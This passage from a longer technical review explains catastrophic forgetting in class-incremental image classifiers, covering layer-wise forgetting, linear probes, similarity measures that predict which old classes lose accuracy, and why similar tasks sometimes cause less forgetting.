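The proof treats the loss as linear over the small change in the model's weights. Under this approximation, training on a new example widens the gap in loss between two old classes if the example's gradient opposes the gradient of the class with the higher loss and agrees with the gradient of the other class. Park and colleagues use this result to give harmful examples less weight in training.

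The approximation has a large error when new classes arrive, but the error shrinks as training continues. Park and colleagues found this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on a variant of it. In the worked example, the lemma predicts that the first update will raise the loss on A by 0.16, but the true rise is 0.31. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.016 and the true rise is 0.017.

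With fixed features, cross-entropy is convex in the output weights, so a linear estimate can underestimate the damage but never overestimate it. An update to the output layer alone therefore always does some harm when the angle between the gradients is above 90°, and it can still do harm when the angle is slightly below 90°. The error also comes at a bad time, because the stability gap occurs at the start of a step.

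### Which layers forget

The update also changes the layers that compute the features. For the features themselves, the gradient is:

gradient for h(x) = Σ_j p_j(x) w_j − w_new

The update therefore moves the woman's features towards the weight vector of "woman" and away from the weight vectors of the classes that the network confuses with it, especially "man". The same layers process photographs of men, so the features of a man are likely to move in a similar direction. Accuracy on "man" can then fall because its weight vector and its features each move away from the other.

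To find out where in the network forgetting occurs, Ramasesh and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five. They trained three types of network on one task and then the other. Each task had its own output layer, and the first task's output layer was not trained during the second task, so the forgetting they observed came from changes in the layers below it.

They first compared each layer's activations before and after the second task, using a similarity score between 0 and 1 called centered kernel alignment. The early layers changed little, while the later ones changed a lot. In another experiment, they froze the earliest layers during the second task. This hardly affected accuracy on that task, so learning it required little change to those layers.

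The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Ramasesh and colleagues trained on two tasks, then restored some layers to the values they had at the end of the first. Restoring the later layers raised accuracy on the first task significantly, and much more than restoring the same number of early layers did. Replay and elastic weight consolidation both reduced forgetting mainly by keeping the later layers more stable.

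These experiments used separate output layers, so they leave out the competition between logits in the worked example. A second set of experiments used a single output layer and kept the categories the same, but changed the kinds of images within them. The early layers were again the most stable. Neither design adds new classes to a shared output layer, so the results show where the features change but not how much those changes matter compared with changes in the output layer.

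### Lost or only misread

A class can lose accuracy because the network's features no longer contain the information needed to recognise it, or because the output layer no longer uses that information correctly. To tell which, researchers usually freeze the rest of the network and train a new output layer, called a linear probe, on the features of the original training images. Any accuracy the probe recovers comes from information the features still contained.

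Ramasesh and colleagues tried a less restricted version, in which the new layer could use the activations from every stage of the network. The figures are accuracies on the first five classes.

| Network | Before the second task | After the second task | New layer on all activations | New layer on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |
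| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |

The new layer recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy in two networks and 83% in the third. The last column shows that the large number of activations alone cannot explain this recovery. However, after the second task the new layer relied more on the early stages, which an ordinary output layer cannot read directly. Using information that survives only in those stages would require new later layers.

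In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained a network on ten tasks drawn from CIFAR-100. They also found that output layers retrained on the final features alone lost much less accuracy than the network's own output layer. They conclude that the loss came mainly from misalignment between the features and the output layer.

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how replay affects forgetting in the features and in the output layer. A small replay memory kept the old classes separable in the features, but the output layer needed a much larger one. The gap between the two kinds of forgetting closed only when the memory contained nearly all the old data. This gap was large when all classes shared an output layer and much smaller when each task had its own. Pre-trained networks had almost no forgetting in their features, even with very little replay.

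They attribute this to having too few exemplars to determine where the boundary between two classes should be. Many different boundaries separate 20 photographs of men from the photographs of women, and most would misclassify some other men. Training makes this worse by drawing the exemplars' features tightly together, so that they no longer show how widely the whole class varies.

### The case for real losses in the features

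Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that such comparisons make features look more durable than they are. A new output layer can do fairly well on classes that the network has never seen, because features learned from other classes are partly useful for them too. They therefore measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from learning a task:

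relative forgetting = (accuracy just after learning − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after learning − accuracy just before learning)

Suppose accuracy with the network's own output layer rises from 20% before a five-class task to 80% after it, and later falls to 25%. It has lost 55 of the 60 points it gained, or 92%. With a retrained output layer, accuracy might rise from 60% to 80% and then fall to 62%, which is a loss of only 18 points but 90% of the gain.

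Hess and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network without replay on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a photograph dataset. Except in the first few tasks, the features lost about as large a share of their gain as the output did. To examine what remained, they repeated the training with one task left out, doing this for each of the first nine tasks. They then compared how well retrained output layers did on the omitted task with features from the network that had learned it and from the one that had not. Immediately after that task, the features of the network that had learned it gave an advantage of 12 to 23 percentage points. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was between 0 and 2 points, so the other tasks could also supply almost all the information that had survived.

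This objection also applies to the results on small replay memories, since Lanzillotta and colleagues measured the absolute loss of accuracy. When Hess and colleagues added replay with 20 exemplars per class, the features lost a smaller share of their gain than without replay. But for every task except the first, they still lost at least as large a share as the output did. Retraining the output layer recovered much of the lost accuracy in these studies, but the researchers disagree about whether this shows that the network has kept what it learned from the old classes. The answer matters more for explaining forgetting than for repairing it, because accuracy that a new output layer can recover is useful wherever it comes from.

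### What happens to individual patterns

A more detailed account divides the features into individual patterns, such as a curved edge or a patch of grass. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, assume that a network stores each pattern as a direction in its activations. Training can rotate this direction or change its length, with three possible consequences:

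- **Overlap:** the direction turns towards that of another pattern, so the network can no longer tell the two apart as clearly.
- **Fading:** the direction becomes shorter, which makes the pattern harder to read if others overlap with it.
- **Misalignment:** the pattern is still distinct, but later layers read the old direction or expect the old strength.

Overlap and fading reduce what Masip and colleagues call a pattern's capacity. If φ_i is the direction of pattern i, its capacity is:

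C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

A pattern at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. If the cosine similarity between two equally strong patterns reaches 0.9, and neither overlaps with anything else, the capacity of each falls to 1 / (1 + 0.81), or 0.55. Later layers can correct simple misalignment by adjusting to the new directions, but they cannot restore lost capacity.

In the cross-entropy analysis, when a pattern is active in new images, the update pushes its direction away from the weight vector of each old class c. The strength of the push depends on p_c(x), the probability the network assigns to c, so it is strong only if the network confuses the new images with that class. Patterns shared by men and women, such as those for faces, would therefore lose much of their value as evidence for "man", while patterns found only in buses would be largely unaffected.

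The practical evidence for this account is still limited. Masip and colleagues tracked the most important patterns in a small vision transformer, a type of image network, as it learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes. With separate output layers, fading seemed to be the main problem, but rebuilding the old output layers to match the patterns' new directions restored accuracy only on the first task. With a shared output layer, the patterns faded less and overlap seemed to matter more. The early layers gained capacity, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found that they stayed stable. Masip and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

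Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, used a related method on networks with separate output layers. They identified the patterns that were active after a task and looked for them again after later tasks. Many seemed to have disappeared, but a single linear transformation of the new features recovered a large share of them. It recovered somewhat fewer as the number of later tasks grew. They counted a pattern as lost only if the transformation did not restore it and a classifier trained to detect it never did so correctly, so many barely detectable patterns did not count as lost.

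### Buses, trains and distinctions never learned

Some information is missing from the features because the network never learned it. For example, in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb and Beyerer trained a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, on 15 classes of objects and then on five more, including "train" and "sheep". The network confused old classes with visually similar new ones, labelling buses, cars and boats as "train", and cows and horses as "sheep". It mostly labelled other old objects as background.

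To find where the network had changed, Kalb and Beyerer fed the activations of a layer in the updated network into the next layer of the old one and measured how well the combination recognised the old classes. The early layers were almost interchangeable. The largest changes were in the decoder, the later part of the network that turns features into a labelled image. In some networks, features that had indicated an old class now counted as evidence for the background.

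They then froze the encoder, the earlier part of the network, and retrained the decoder on all classes. The table gives results for the setting closest to ordinary image classification, in which old objects never appear in the new images. The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. The score is the average over all classes.

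| Training method | Before retraining the decoder | After retraining the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 29.4% | 36.9% |
| Replay, 20 exemplars per class | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Joint training | 53.8% | 54.6% |

Retraining helped most where the original score was lowest, so part of the loss came from misreading features the network still had. But plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation remained well below joint training, and their networks still confused buses, cars and boats with trains, and cows and horses with sheep. Protecting the old features was not enough, because earlier training had never required features that distinguish a bus from a train. Kalb and Beyerer suggest that replay does better because it trains on old and new classes together.

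If two classes have nearly identical features, an update that raises the logit of one will raise it almost as much on images of the other, and no choice of output weights can separate them well. This is the same problem as in the earlier illustration with colour and shape.

### Finding the kind of loss for each class

A developer can separate these losses by retraining only the output layer, using the same number of training images from every class learned so far, and then testing each class again. Probes like those of Hess and colleagues, which only distinguish between classes within one task, would miss the confusion between "man" and "woman".

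Retrained accuracy minus current accuracy measures how much accuracy is lost because the network uses its features incorrectly. Joint-training accuracy minus retrained accuracy measures how much is lost because information is missing from the features. These add up to the loss from sequential training calculated earlier. The table continues the six-class example, with invented figures for the retrained layer.

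| Old class | Current | Output layer retrained | Joint training | Misread | Missing from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 32% | 58% | 68% | 26 | 10 |
| boy | 42% | 46% | 48% | 4 | 2 |
| apple | 52% | 56% | 76% | 4 | 20 |
| wolf | 68% | 77% | 79% | 9 | 2 |
| bus | 76% | 79% | 80% | 3 | 1 |
| cloud | 84% | 83% | 82% | −1 | −1 |

Accuracy on both "man" and "apple" drops sharply after sequential training. A better output layer could recover most of the lost accuracy on "man" but little of it on "apple", because recognizing apples requires features that separate them from pears.

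To find out whether the network once had such features, the developer can train an output layer for all nine classes on the features of a copy saved before the second step. If "apple" scores about 75% with this layer, the second step destroyed useful information. If it scores about 56%, the information was probably never there. In the confusion matrix of the retrained layer, errors concentrated on "pear" suggest a missing distinction between old and new classes, while errors spread over the other old classes suggest that the network has lost information it once had.

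The test needs far more old images than a typical replay memory contains. With only 20 exemplars of "man", the retrained layer could misplace the boundary just as the original did, and the developer would wrongly blame the features. The developer should run the test while the full training sets are still available.

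## Using similarity to predict which old classes will suffer

Retraining the output layer shows where the network lost accuracy, but only after a step is over. Before the step, the developer has the old network and the images of the new classes, which may be enough to estimate which old classes are at risk. If a new class most harms the old classes that resemble it, a similarity score calculated in advance should predict how the old classes will rank by forgetting. Xu and colleagues found a fairly strong relationship between similarity and forgetting in 2024. Tamajo and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2026 and found that the relationship weakens after the second step.

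### Five measures of similarity

Several of these measures use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Measure | What it compares | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | The new class's images with the old class's weight vector | The network before the step and the new images |
| Cosine similarity of mean features | The average features of the two classes | The same, plus images or a stored average for each old class |
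| Cosine similarity in a jointly trained network | The average features in a network that has learned every class | The full training data of all classes |
| Label hierarchy | The positions of the two classes in a tree of categories | An existing classification |
| Text embeddings of class names | Vectors that a language model computes from the names | The names alone |

The hierarchy and the text embeddings do not depend on what the network has learned. They are easy to obtain but crude. CIFAR-100 groups "apple" with both "pear" and "mushroom", so the grouping cannot show which of the two is closer to "apple". Text embeddings can also mislead when a class name is ambiguous. In CIFAR-100, "ray" is a fish, but a language model might place the word near "beam".

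The other measures depend on a particular network's features, and networks can differ in which classes they represent as alike. Xu and Kao (2025), in *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition*, showed this with images of coloured shapes. One network learned to separate blue circles from red rectangles, for which colour is enough. Another also learned red circles, so it needed shape as well. They then froze both networks and trained new output layers to tell green circles from green rectangles. Accuracy was 70.5% with the first network's features and 87.3% with the second's. Similarly, "man" and "woman" may be less alike in a network that has already learned to separate "boy" from "girl".

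### Ranking old classes by mean logit

The mean logit is the easiest of these measures to calculate. The developer runs all n images of a new class through the network as it stands before the step and averages the score for each old class c:

S_c = (1/n) Σ_k z_c(x_k)

The output layer is linear, so S_c also equals the dot product of the old class's weight vector and the new class's average features, plus the old class's bias if it has one. Training tends to align each weight vector with the average features of its class, so the mean logit is close to an unnormalized cosine similarity between the two classes' average features.

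The softmax gradient gives a reason to use logits, since an update on a new image x pushes down the logit of old class c in proportion to p_c(x). The logarithm of this probability is:

ln p_c(x) = z_c(x) − ln Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The last term is the same for every old class, so ranking old classes by mean logit gives the same order as ranking them by mean log-probability. The classes at the top will usually receive the strongest push when training begins.

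The match is imperfect because an average of logarithms gives little weight to a few very high probabilities. Suppose class A has logits of 2 and 2 on two new images, class B has 5 and −2, and a third class has 0 on both. A has the higher mean logit, 2 against 1.5, but B has the slightly higher mean probability, 48% against 46%. The mean logit also does not include the rise in the new class's logit, and that rise caused most of the loss for the less similar class in the earlier two-class example.

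The next table applies the measure to the six-class example. The logits are invented, and the last column repeats the forgetting scores from before.

| Old class | "woman" | "girl" | "pear" | Mean of the three | Highest of the three | Class-level forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 5.0 | 3.4 | −0.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| boy | 2.8 | 4.6 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| apple | −1.6 | −1.2 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.35 |
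| wolf | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| bus | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| cloud | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.05 |

For "woman" alone, the ranking begins with "man" and "boy". For "pear", "apple" is far ahead of everything else. To get one ranking for the whole step, the developer has to combine the three columns. Taking the mean places "wolf" above "apple", because two of the three new classes look nothing like apples. Taking the highest value puts all six classes in the right order.

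### The correlation on CIFAR-100

Xu and colleagues trained 12 networks, one for each combination of four replay methods and three class sequences. Each sequence began with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest ten, five or two at a time. The methods were plain replay, LUCIR, iCaRL, which also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, and BiC, which corrects the output layer's bias towards new classes. All four kept the usual 20 exemplars per class. To measure similarity, they fed images of the later 50 classes into the network that had learned only the first 50. They then compared each old class's mean logit for these images with its class-level forgetting at the end of the sequence.

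Old classes with higher similarity tended to lose more. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points in a plot follow a straight line, reached 0.6. Xu and colleagues give only this figure, not one for each of the 12 networks, so the relationship may have been weaker in some of them. If the figure comes from a single network with 50 old classes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a correlation, but its true strength is uncertain.

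They compared the measures indirectly, by how much each one helped their remedy, CLAD. CLAD pushes the features of a new class away from those of the old classes most similar to it, and it used each measure to select either 5% or 10% of the old classes for each new class. The table shows average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 with LUCIR and steps of ten classes, averaged over three runs.

| Measure used to select old classes | 5% selected | 10% selected |
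|---|---|---|
| None (LUCIR without CLAD) | 66.16% | 66.16% |
| Cosine similarity, jointly trained network | 65.84% | 65.90% |
| Mean logit | 67.06% | 67.57% |
| Cosine similarity | 67.22% | 67.45% |

Mean logits and cosine similarity worked about equally well, each slightly ahead in one column. Similarities from the jointly trained network gave slightly worse results than using no remedy. Selecting old classes at random also lowered accuracy, so the jointly trained network may have been hardly better than chance for this purpose.

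Xu and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding the jointly trained network. A developer who is adding classes in steps does not have one, and its features differ greatly from those of a network that is still changing. Only the second reason can explain the lower accuracy, since the researchers had a jointly trained network for their comparison. That network had probably already learned to separate "man" from "woman", which may make its features for the two classes less similar than those of a network that has never learned "woman". The comparison shows only which measure is most useful to CLAD, not how strongly each one correlates with forgetting.

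### A weaker result at the third step

Tamajo and colleagues tested the mean logit on the 1,200 steps described earlier, using Spearman's rank correlation instead of Pearson's. The middle column excludes the steps that introduced half of the classes, because no third step introduced that many.

| Dataset | Second step, all sizes | Second step, 10% or 20% of classes | Third step, 10% or 20% of classes |
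|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

(The main text of the paper gives the last figure as 0.25.)

The correlation at the second step on CIFAR-100 is close to the 0.6 that Xu and colleagues found, and it holds across many class orders. By the third step, however, it has fallen by over 40% on both datasets. Tamajo and colleagues conclude that similarity at the start of a step explains only a limited part of imbalanced forgetting.

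Noise in the test accuracies accounts for some of the difference between the datasets. Based on the earlier noise estimates, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. The same noise is present at both steps, so it does not explain the drop from the second step to the third.

Part of that fall may come from the test combining old and recent losses. Class-level forgetting measures everything a class has lost since the network first learned it, but the mean logit is computed only on the classes about to arrive. Suppose "man" arrives in the first step, "woman" in the second and only vehicles in the third. After the third step, "man" will still have a high forgetting score because of "woman", although its mean logit on vehicles was low. This mismatch cannot occur at the second step, because every old class has been through only one step since it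 was learned.

The scale of the logits can cause another error. Task-recency bias gives classes from the second step larger weights than classes from the first, so their logits may be higher even on images that don't resemble them. A ranking that combines both groups would then overestimate the risk to the second-step classes.

These two problems are probably not the whole explanation. During training, Tamajo and colleagues also recorded a gradient-based measure of interference from new classes. It too covers only the current step, yet its correlation on CIFAR-100 fell only from 0.75 to 0.65. A fairer test of the mean logit would count only the accuracy lost during the third step and rank the classes from each earlier step separately, both of which a developer can easily do.

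Xu and colleagues avoided the mismatch by following only classes from the first step and measuring how similar those classes were to all later ones. Their figure of 0.6 is therefore comparable with the results for the second step, but it provides little evidence about classes added to the network later.

### Picking five classes out of fifty

A correlation of 0.6 means that similarity accounts for 36% of the variance in forgetting between classes. At 0.25, it accounts for about 6%. A developer who wants to protect the five of 50 classes that will lose the most would find it more useful to know how many of those five a shortlist would contain. If similarity and forgetting both follow bell-shaped distributions, the expected numbers are roughly as follows.

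| Correlation | Shortlist of 5 | Shortlist of 10 | Shortlist of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

At 0.6, the five most similar classes would include about two of the five that lose the most, four times as many as a random choice would. To catch nearly all five, the developer would have to shortlist 25 classes, half of the total. At 0.25, even that shortlist would miss one or two.

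Such errors are tolerable when a remedy uses few resources per class, because protecting a few classes unnecessarily does little harm. The ranking is a poor basis for removing protection from classes that appear safe, such as by deleting their exemplars. In either case, the developer needs to test every class after the step.

### Other explanations for the correlation

The 12 networks in the original study amount to far fewer than 12 independent tests. All three sequences came from the same shuffle, so they had the same 50 old classes and the same 50 later ones, grouped into steps of different sizes. If the shuffle happened to create a few very close pairs, those pairs would raise the correlation in every network. The re-test removes this concern for the second step because it sampled many orders.

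The correlation may also include losses that better training could not prevent, such as 22 of the 28 points that "boy" lost in the earlier example. Ranking the six classes by their highest logit gives the same order as ranking them by total forgetting. If we count only the loss from sequential training, "boy" falls from second place to fourth, which lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.83. Similarity can therefore predict which classes will lose accuracy without predicting which ones a remedy can help.

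Classes that were difficult from the start cause a related problem. The network may give such a class moderate scores on many kinds of images, which raises its apparent similarity to new classes. Its low initial accuracy also makes its forgetting score more sensitive to small losses. To check, a developer can calculate a partial correlation, which measures how similarity and forgetting vary together among classes with the same initial accuracy. If it is much lower than the ordinary correlation, the similarity score mostly reflects how difficult the classes were.

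Forgetting also depends on how varied a class is. Twenty exemplars may represent oranges well but leave out many kinds of houses. Tamajo and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that classes with simpler data suffer less from the same amount of interference from new classes. Comparing a new class with an old one does not measure how well the exemplars represent the old class.

Averaging over new classes can hide the one that causes the forgetting, as it did with "pear". The problem grows with the number of new classes. If "apple" has a mean logit of 4.3 on "pear" and −1 on 49 other new classes, its average is −0.9, lower than that of an old class with a logit of 0 on all 50. Xu and colleagues mention both average and maximum similarity when describing their plot, so it is not entirely clear which one produced the 0.6. CLAD avoids the problem by ranking the old classes separately for each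 new class. A developer can do the same and then combine the top few classes from each list.

Finally, the score is fixed before training begins, while the features keep changing. In the longest sequence, the score used the network's features after the first step to predict the effects of classes that arrived up to 25 steps later. CLAD recalculates the logits before every step, which helps, but changes within a step can still make two classes more or less alike. Tamajo and colleagues add that the score leaves out the exemplars, which affect every update.

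### Evidence from detection, segmentation and text

Research on object detection supports the first part of the argument, that a network initially treats a new class as a similar old one. A detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. In *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 70 classes from COCO, a large photo collection, and then added ten more. Before learning the new classes, the detector often labelled new objects as similar old ones. After the second step, a baseline detector mistook an oven (an old class) for a microwave (a new one), and a carrot for an apple. These are selected examples, and the study does not test whether the old classes most often confused with new ones early on later lost the most accuracy.

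Object detection also has a cause of forgetting that cannot be predicted from similarity. Images for a new step may contain unlabeled objects from old classes, and the detector can learn to treat them as background. An old class such as "person" could therefore suffer because people often appear beside the new objects, even if the two look nothing alike.

*Weakly Supervised Incremental Segmentation via Semantic Anchors and Spatial Arbitration* (2026) describes the same kind of confusion between similar classes that Kalb and Beyerer found in segmentation, such as between horses and sheep or sofas and chairs. But the damage may extend beyond the most similar classes. In *SELECT* (2026), a network learned three classes and then "sheep". It did better on every group of classes when the starting values for "sheep" came from similar old classes than when they came from unrelated ones. The gap was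 largest in the third group, which *SELECT* interprets as a sign that forgetting spreads beyond the classes in direct conflict. A ranking by similarity would miss these other classes.

The training method can also weaken the correlation between similarity and forgetting. *IPSeg* (2025), another segmentation method, kept its accuracy high even when similar classes arrived in different steps. A developer who changes the training method should therefore measure the correlation again.

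In text classification, *InfoCL* (2023) used the cosine distance between average features to find the 20% of classes most easily confused with others, such as the relations "director" and "screenwriter". Its training method lost less accuracy on these classes than the alternatives. That supports using the measure to find classes worth protecting, but showing that these classes are more vulnerable would require comparing them with the other 80%.

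A new test needs accuracy changes for individual classes and a similarity score for every old class, calculated before each step. Some studies already publish the accuracy changes. On aerial images, *STAR-IOD* (2026) reports almost no loss for toll stations and a drop of 4.4% for service areas. *DesCLIP* (2025) measures the change for each class in a model pre-trained on images and text, and its harder tasks include near-identical aircraft such as the Boeing 727-200 and 737-200. Look-alike aircraft would be an especially useful case because a label hierarchy would put them all in one group, while mean logits could still rank them.

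## Why similar tasks sometimes cause less forgetting

Within a single network, the old classes most similar to the new ones tend to lose the most accuracy. Yet several studies that compare whole tasks report less forgetting when the new task resembles the old one. These studies differ in how they define similarity, which accuracies they compare and how they label similar images, which explains much of the conflict.

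### Two experiments with opposite results

Ramasesh and colleagues found both patterns in CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include animals (such as cats and horses) and objects (such as ships and trucks).

In a two-class experiment, a network first learned to tell ships from trucks, then learned to tell either planes from cars or cats from horses. Accuracy on ships and trucks fell less after training on planes and cars than after training on cats and horses. Likewise, a network that had first learned cats and horses lost less accuracy on them after training on deer and dogs than after training on ships and trucks.

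In a four-class experiment, the network first learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together, then trained only on planes and cars. This time it lost more accuracy on ships and trucks, which are similar to the new classes, than on deer and dogs.

Ramasesh and colleagues repeated both experiments on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the old classes.

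| Old classes | After ten new animals | After ten new artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten animals, learned alone | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| Ten artifacts, learned alone | 37.2 | 28.8 |
| Animals, learned together with artifacts | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| Artifacts, learned together with animals | 15.3 | 23.3 |

When the network had learned only one group, a similar second task did 8 to 9 points less damage than a dissimilar one. When it had learned both animals and artifacts, the group similar to the second task lost more than the other, by 2.2 points after training on new animals and 2.7 points after training on new artifacts. These last two differences are less certain, because each of the four figures behind them has a margin of 2 to 3 points.

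The two experiments also make different comparisons. The two-class experiment compares the same old classes after different second tasks, while the four-class experiment compares different old classes after the same second task. The first kind of comparison removes the conflict in the third row of the table, where old animals lost slightly less after new animals than after new artifacts, just as they did when learned alone. But in the fourth row, old artifacts lost 8 points more after new artifacts than after new animals, so the choice of comparison explains only part of the conflict.

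In another experiment, a network with a single output layer learned six broad categories from CIFAR-100, including large carnivores (bears and leopards), medium mammals (foxes and porcupines) and small mammals (hamsters and mice). The researchers then replaced the animals in the two mammal categories with possums, raccoons, shrews and squirrels. Of the four unchanged categories, large carnivores lost more accuracy than electrical devices, food containers or vehicles.

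### What the network has learned to tell apart

Ramasesh and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing both that forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar and that the relevant similarity is in the network's features. This similarity depends on what the network has had to distinguish.

A network trained only on ships and trucks has not been trained to represent animals differently from objects. Its features for cats and horses therefore overlap heavily with its features for ships, as do its features for planes and cars. A second task using either pair is very similar to the first, but cats and horses are slightly less similar and cause more forgetting. A network trained first on two animals and two objects has learned to separate the two groups. When it then learns new objects, their features overlap little with those of the old animals, so it mostly retains the animals.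 They overlap moderately with those of the old objects, so it forgets more of those.

To check this, Ramasesh and colleagues measured the overlap between tasks. As before, the overlap of two images is the dot product of their feature vectors. Their score, called trace overlap, is:

trace overlap = S₁₂ / √(S₁₁ × S₂₂)

Here S₁₂ is the sum of the squared overlaps between every image of the first task and every image of the second, and S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the same sums within each task. The score is 1 if the two tasks have identical features and 0 if the features of one are all at right angles to those of the other. Both second tasks in the two-class experiment scored close to 1, while the score between animals and objects in the four-class experiment was clearly lower.

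They also changed the overlap directly. A network learned planes and cars, then deer and dogs. In one version, the first task had a third category, "other", with random images from the six classes that appeared in neither task. This encouraged the network to represent animals differently from planes and cars before it had seen any deer or dogs. The trace overlap and the forgetting both fell in all three types of network they tested. The result supports the claim that a network forgets less when it represents the new task differently, but it does not test the theory's other claim, that very similar tasks also cause little forgetting.

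### The frozen-feature bound

The mathematical argument starts from the earlier result for a step in which only the output layer trains. Let h(x) be the fixed features of an old image x, and let f(x) be one of its logits. For each new image x′, let g(x′) be the rate at which the loss rises with that logit. One update then changes the old image's logit by:

change in f(x) = −η Σ g(x′) [h(x′)·h(x)]

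The sum multiplies two lists of numbers, the overlaps and the loss gradients, entry by entry. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum is never larger than the product of the two lists' lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares:

|change in f(x)| ≤ η × ‖overlaps‖ × ‖loss gradients‖

Suppose there are 100 new images, each with an overlap of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4. The vector of overlaps has length 5 and the vector of gradients has length 4, so the logit can change by at most 20η. If each overlap falls to 0.05, the limit falls to 2η.

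The bound implies that a new task with little overlap is safe, but not that a large overlap is harmful. If half the gradients in the example were +0.4 and the other half −0.4, they would cancel and the old logit would not change. Further training on the same images and labels, mentioned earlier, is another harmless case.

Forgetting therefore peaks at intermediate similarity only if the gradients also shrink as the tasks become more alike. They shrink if similar images have the same correct output in both tasks, because the network then already gets most of the new images right.

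### How the labels change the pattern

A calculation shows how much this condition matters. Suppose a linear model's feature vectors all have length 1 and its weight vector equals an old image's features, so the old image gets its correct score of 1. A new image whose features have a dot product of s with the old image's features starts with a score of s. Training moves that score to a target t by adding (t − s) times the new features to the weights, which changes the old image's score by s(t − s).

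| Overlap | Change in old score, new target 1 | Change in old score, new target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | +0.19 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the new image has the same target as the old one, the error is largest at an overlap of 0.5 and zero at overlaps of 0 and 1. When the new image's target is 0, the error grows steadily with the overlap. The second case resembles class-incremental learning, where the score for "man" should be high on photographs of men and low on photographs of women, however similar the photographs are.

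The first case applies to models that predict numbers, where any change from the correct score is an error. In a classifier, a higher score for the correct class would do no harm. The calculation also covers only one image from each task, so it explains the two patterns but cannot predict where the peak will fall in a real network.

### Mixing images and rotating features

To look for the peak in a real network, Ramasesh and colleagues first trained one on a two-class task with an "other" category. For the second task, they blended pairs of images, one from each task, pixel by pixel, and combined the labels in the same proportions. The trace overlap rose steadily as the share of old images increased. Accuracy on the first task was lowest at a mixing fraction of about 0.1 to 0.2, rather than at either extreme.

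The paper's formula defines the fraction as the share of the new task, but the plot's caption defines it as the share of the old one. It is therefore unclear which task made up most of the blend that caused the most forgetting. The caption is more plausible, because a blend with 80% to 90% of the old images and labels should cause little forgetting. If the caption is right, the worst blend was mostly new images with a little of the old task mixed in.

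Blending in a higher share of old images changes the similarity, but it also adds replay, because each blended image contains part of an old image with part of its correct label. Accuracy would therefore recover when the share of old images is high, even if similarity had no effect. The experiment does show a peak, but it cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of replay.

In a further experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues varied only the overlap between tasks. They froze a small network's features after it had learned cars and planes, then rotated the features of the second task, cats and horses, by a chosen angle. Forgetting was lowest after large rotations. When they made the two tasks' features orthogonal, predictions on the first task stayed constant, even though the output weights changed considerably. This is strong evidence that dissimilar tasks cause little forgetting,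 at least when the features are frozen. The evidence that very similar tasks also cause little forgetting is weaker and comes mainly from tasks whose labels agree.

### Later theory

In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied how the similarity between tasks affects forgetting. In this setup, a fixed "teacher" network produces the correct answers and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. Each teacher represents a task, so researchers can set the similarity of two tasks exactly. As Cao, Cheng and Shen recount in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), the study found that when tasks depended on similar features, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. Tasks can also differ in how they combine their features into an answer, and the two kinds of similarity interact in complicated ways.

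*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes that forgetting depends on how a network reuses its hidden units. If the new task is nearly the same as the old one, the network can reuse its existing units with little change. If the task is very different, the network activates unused units and leaves the old ones mostly unchanged. If the tasks are moderately similar, it reuses units that only roughly fit the new task, and adapting them harms performance on the old task. This explanation assumes that the network has spare units, which a network with many classes may not have.

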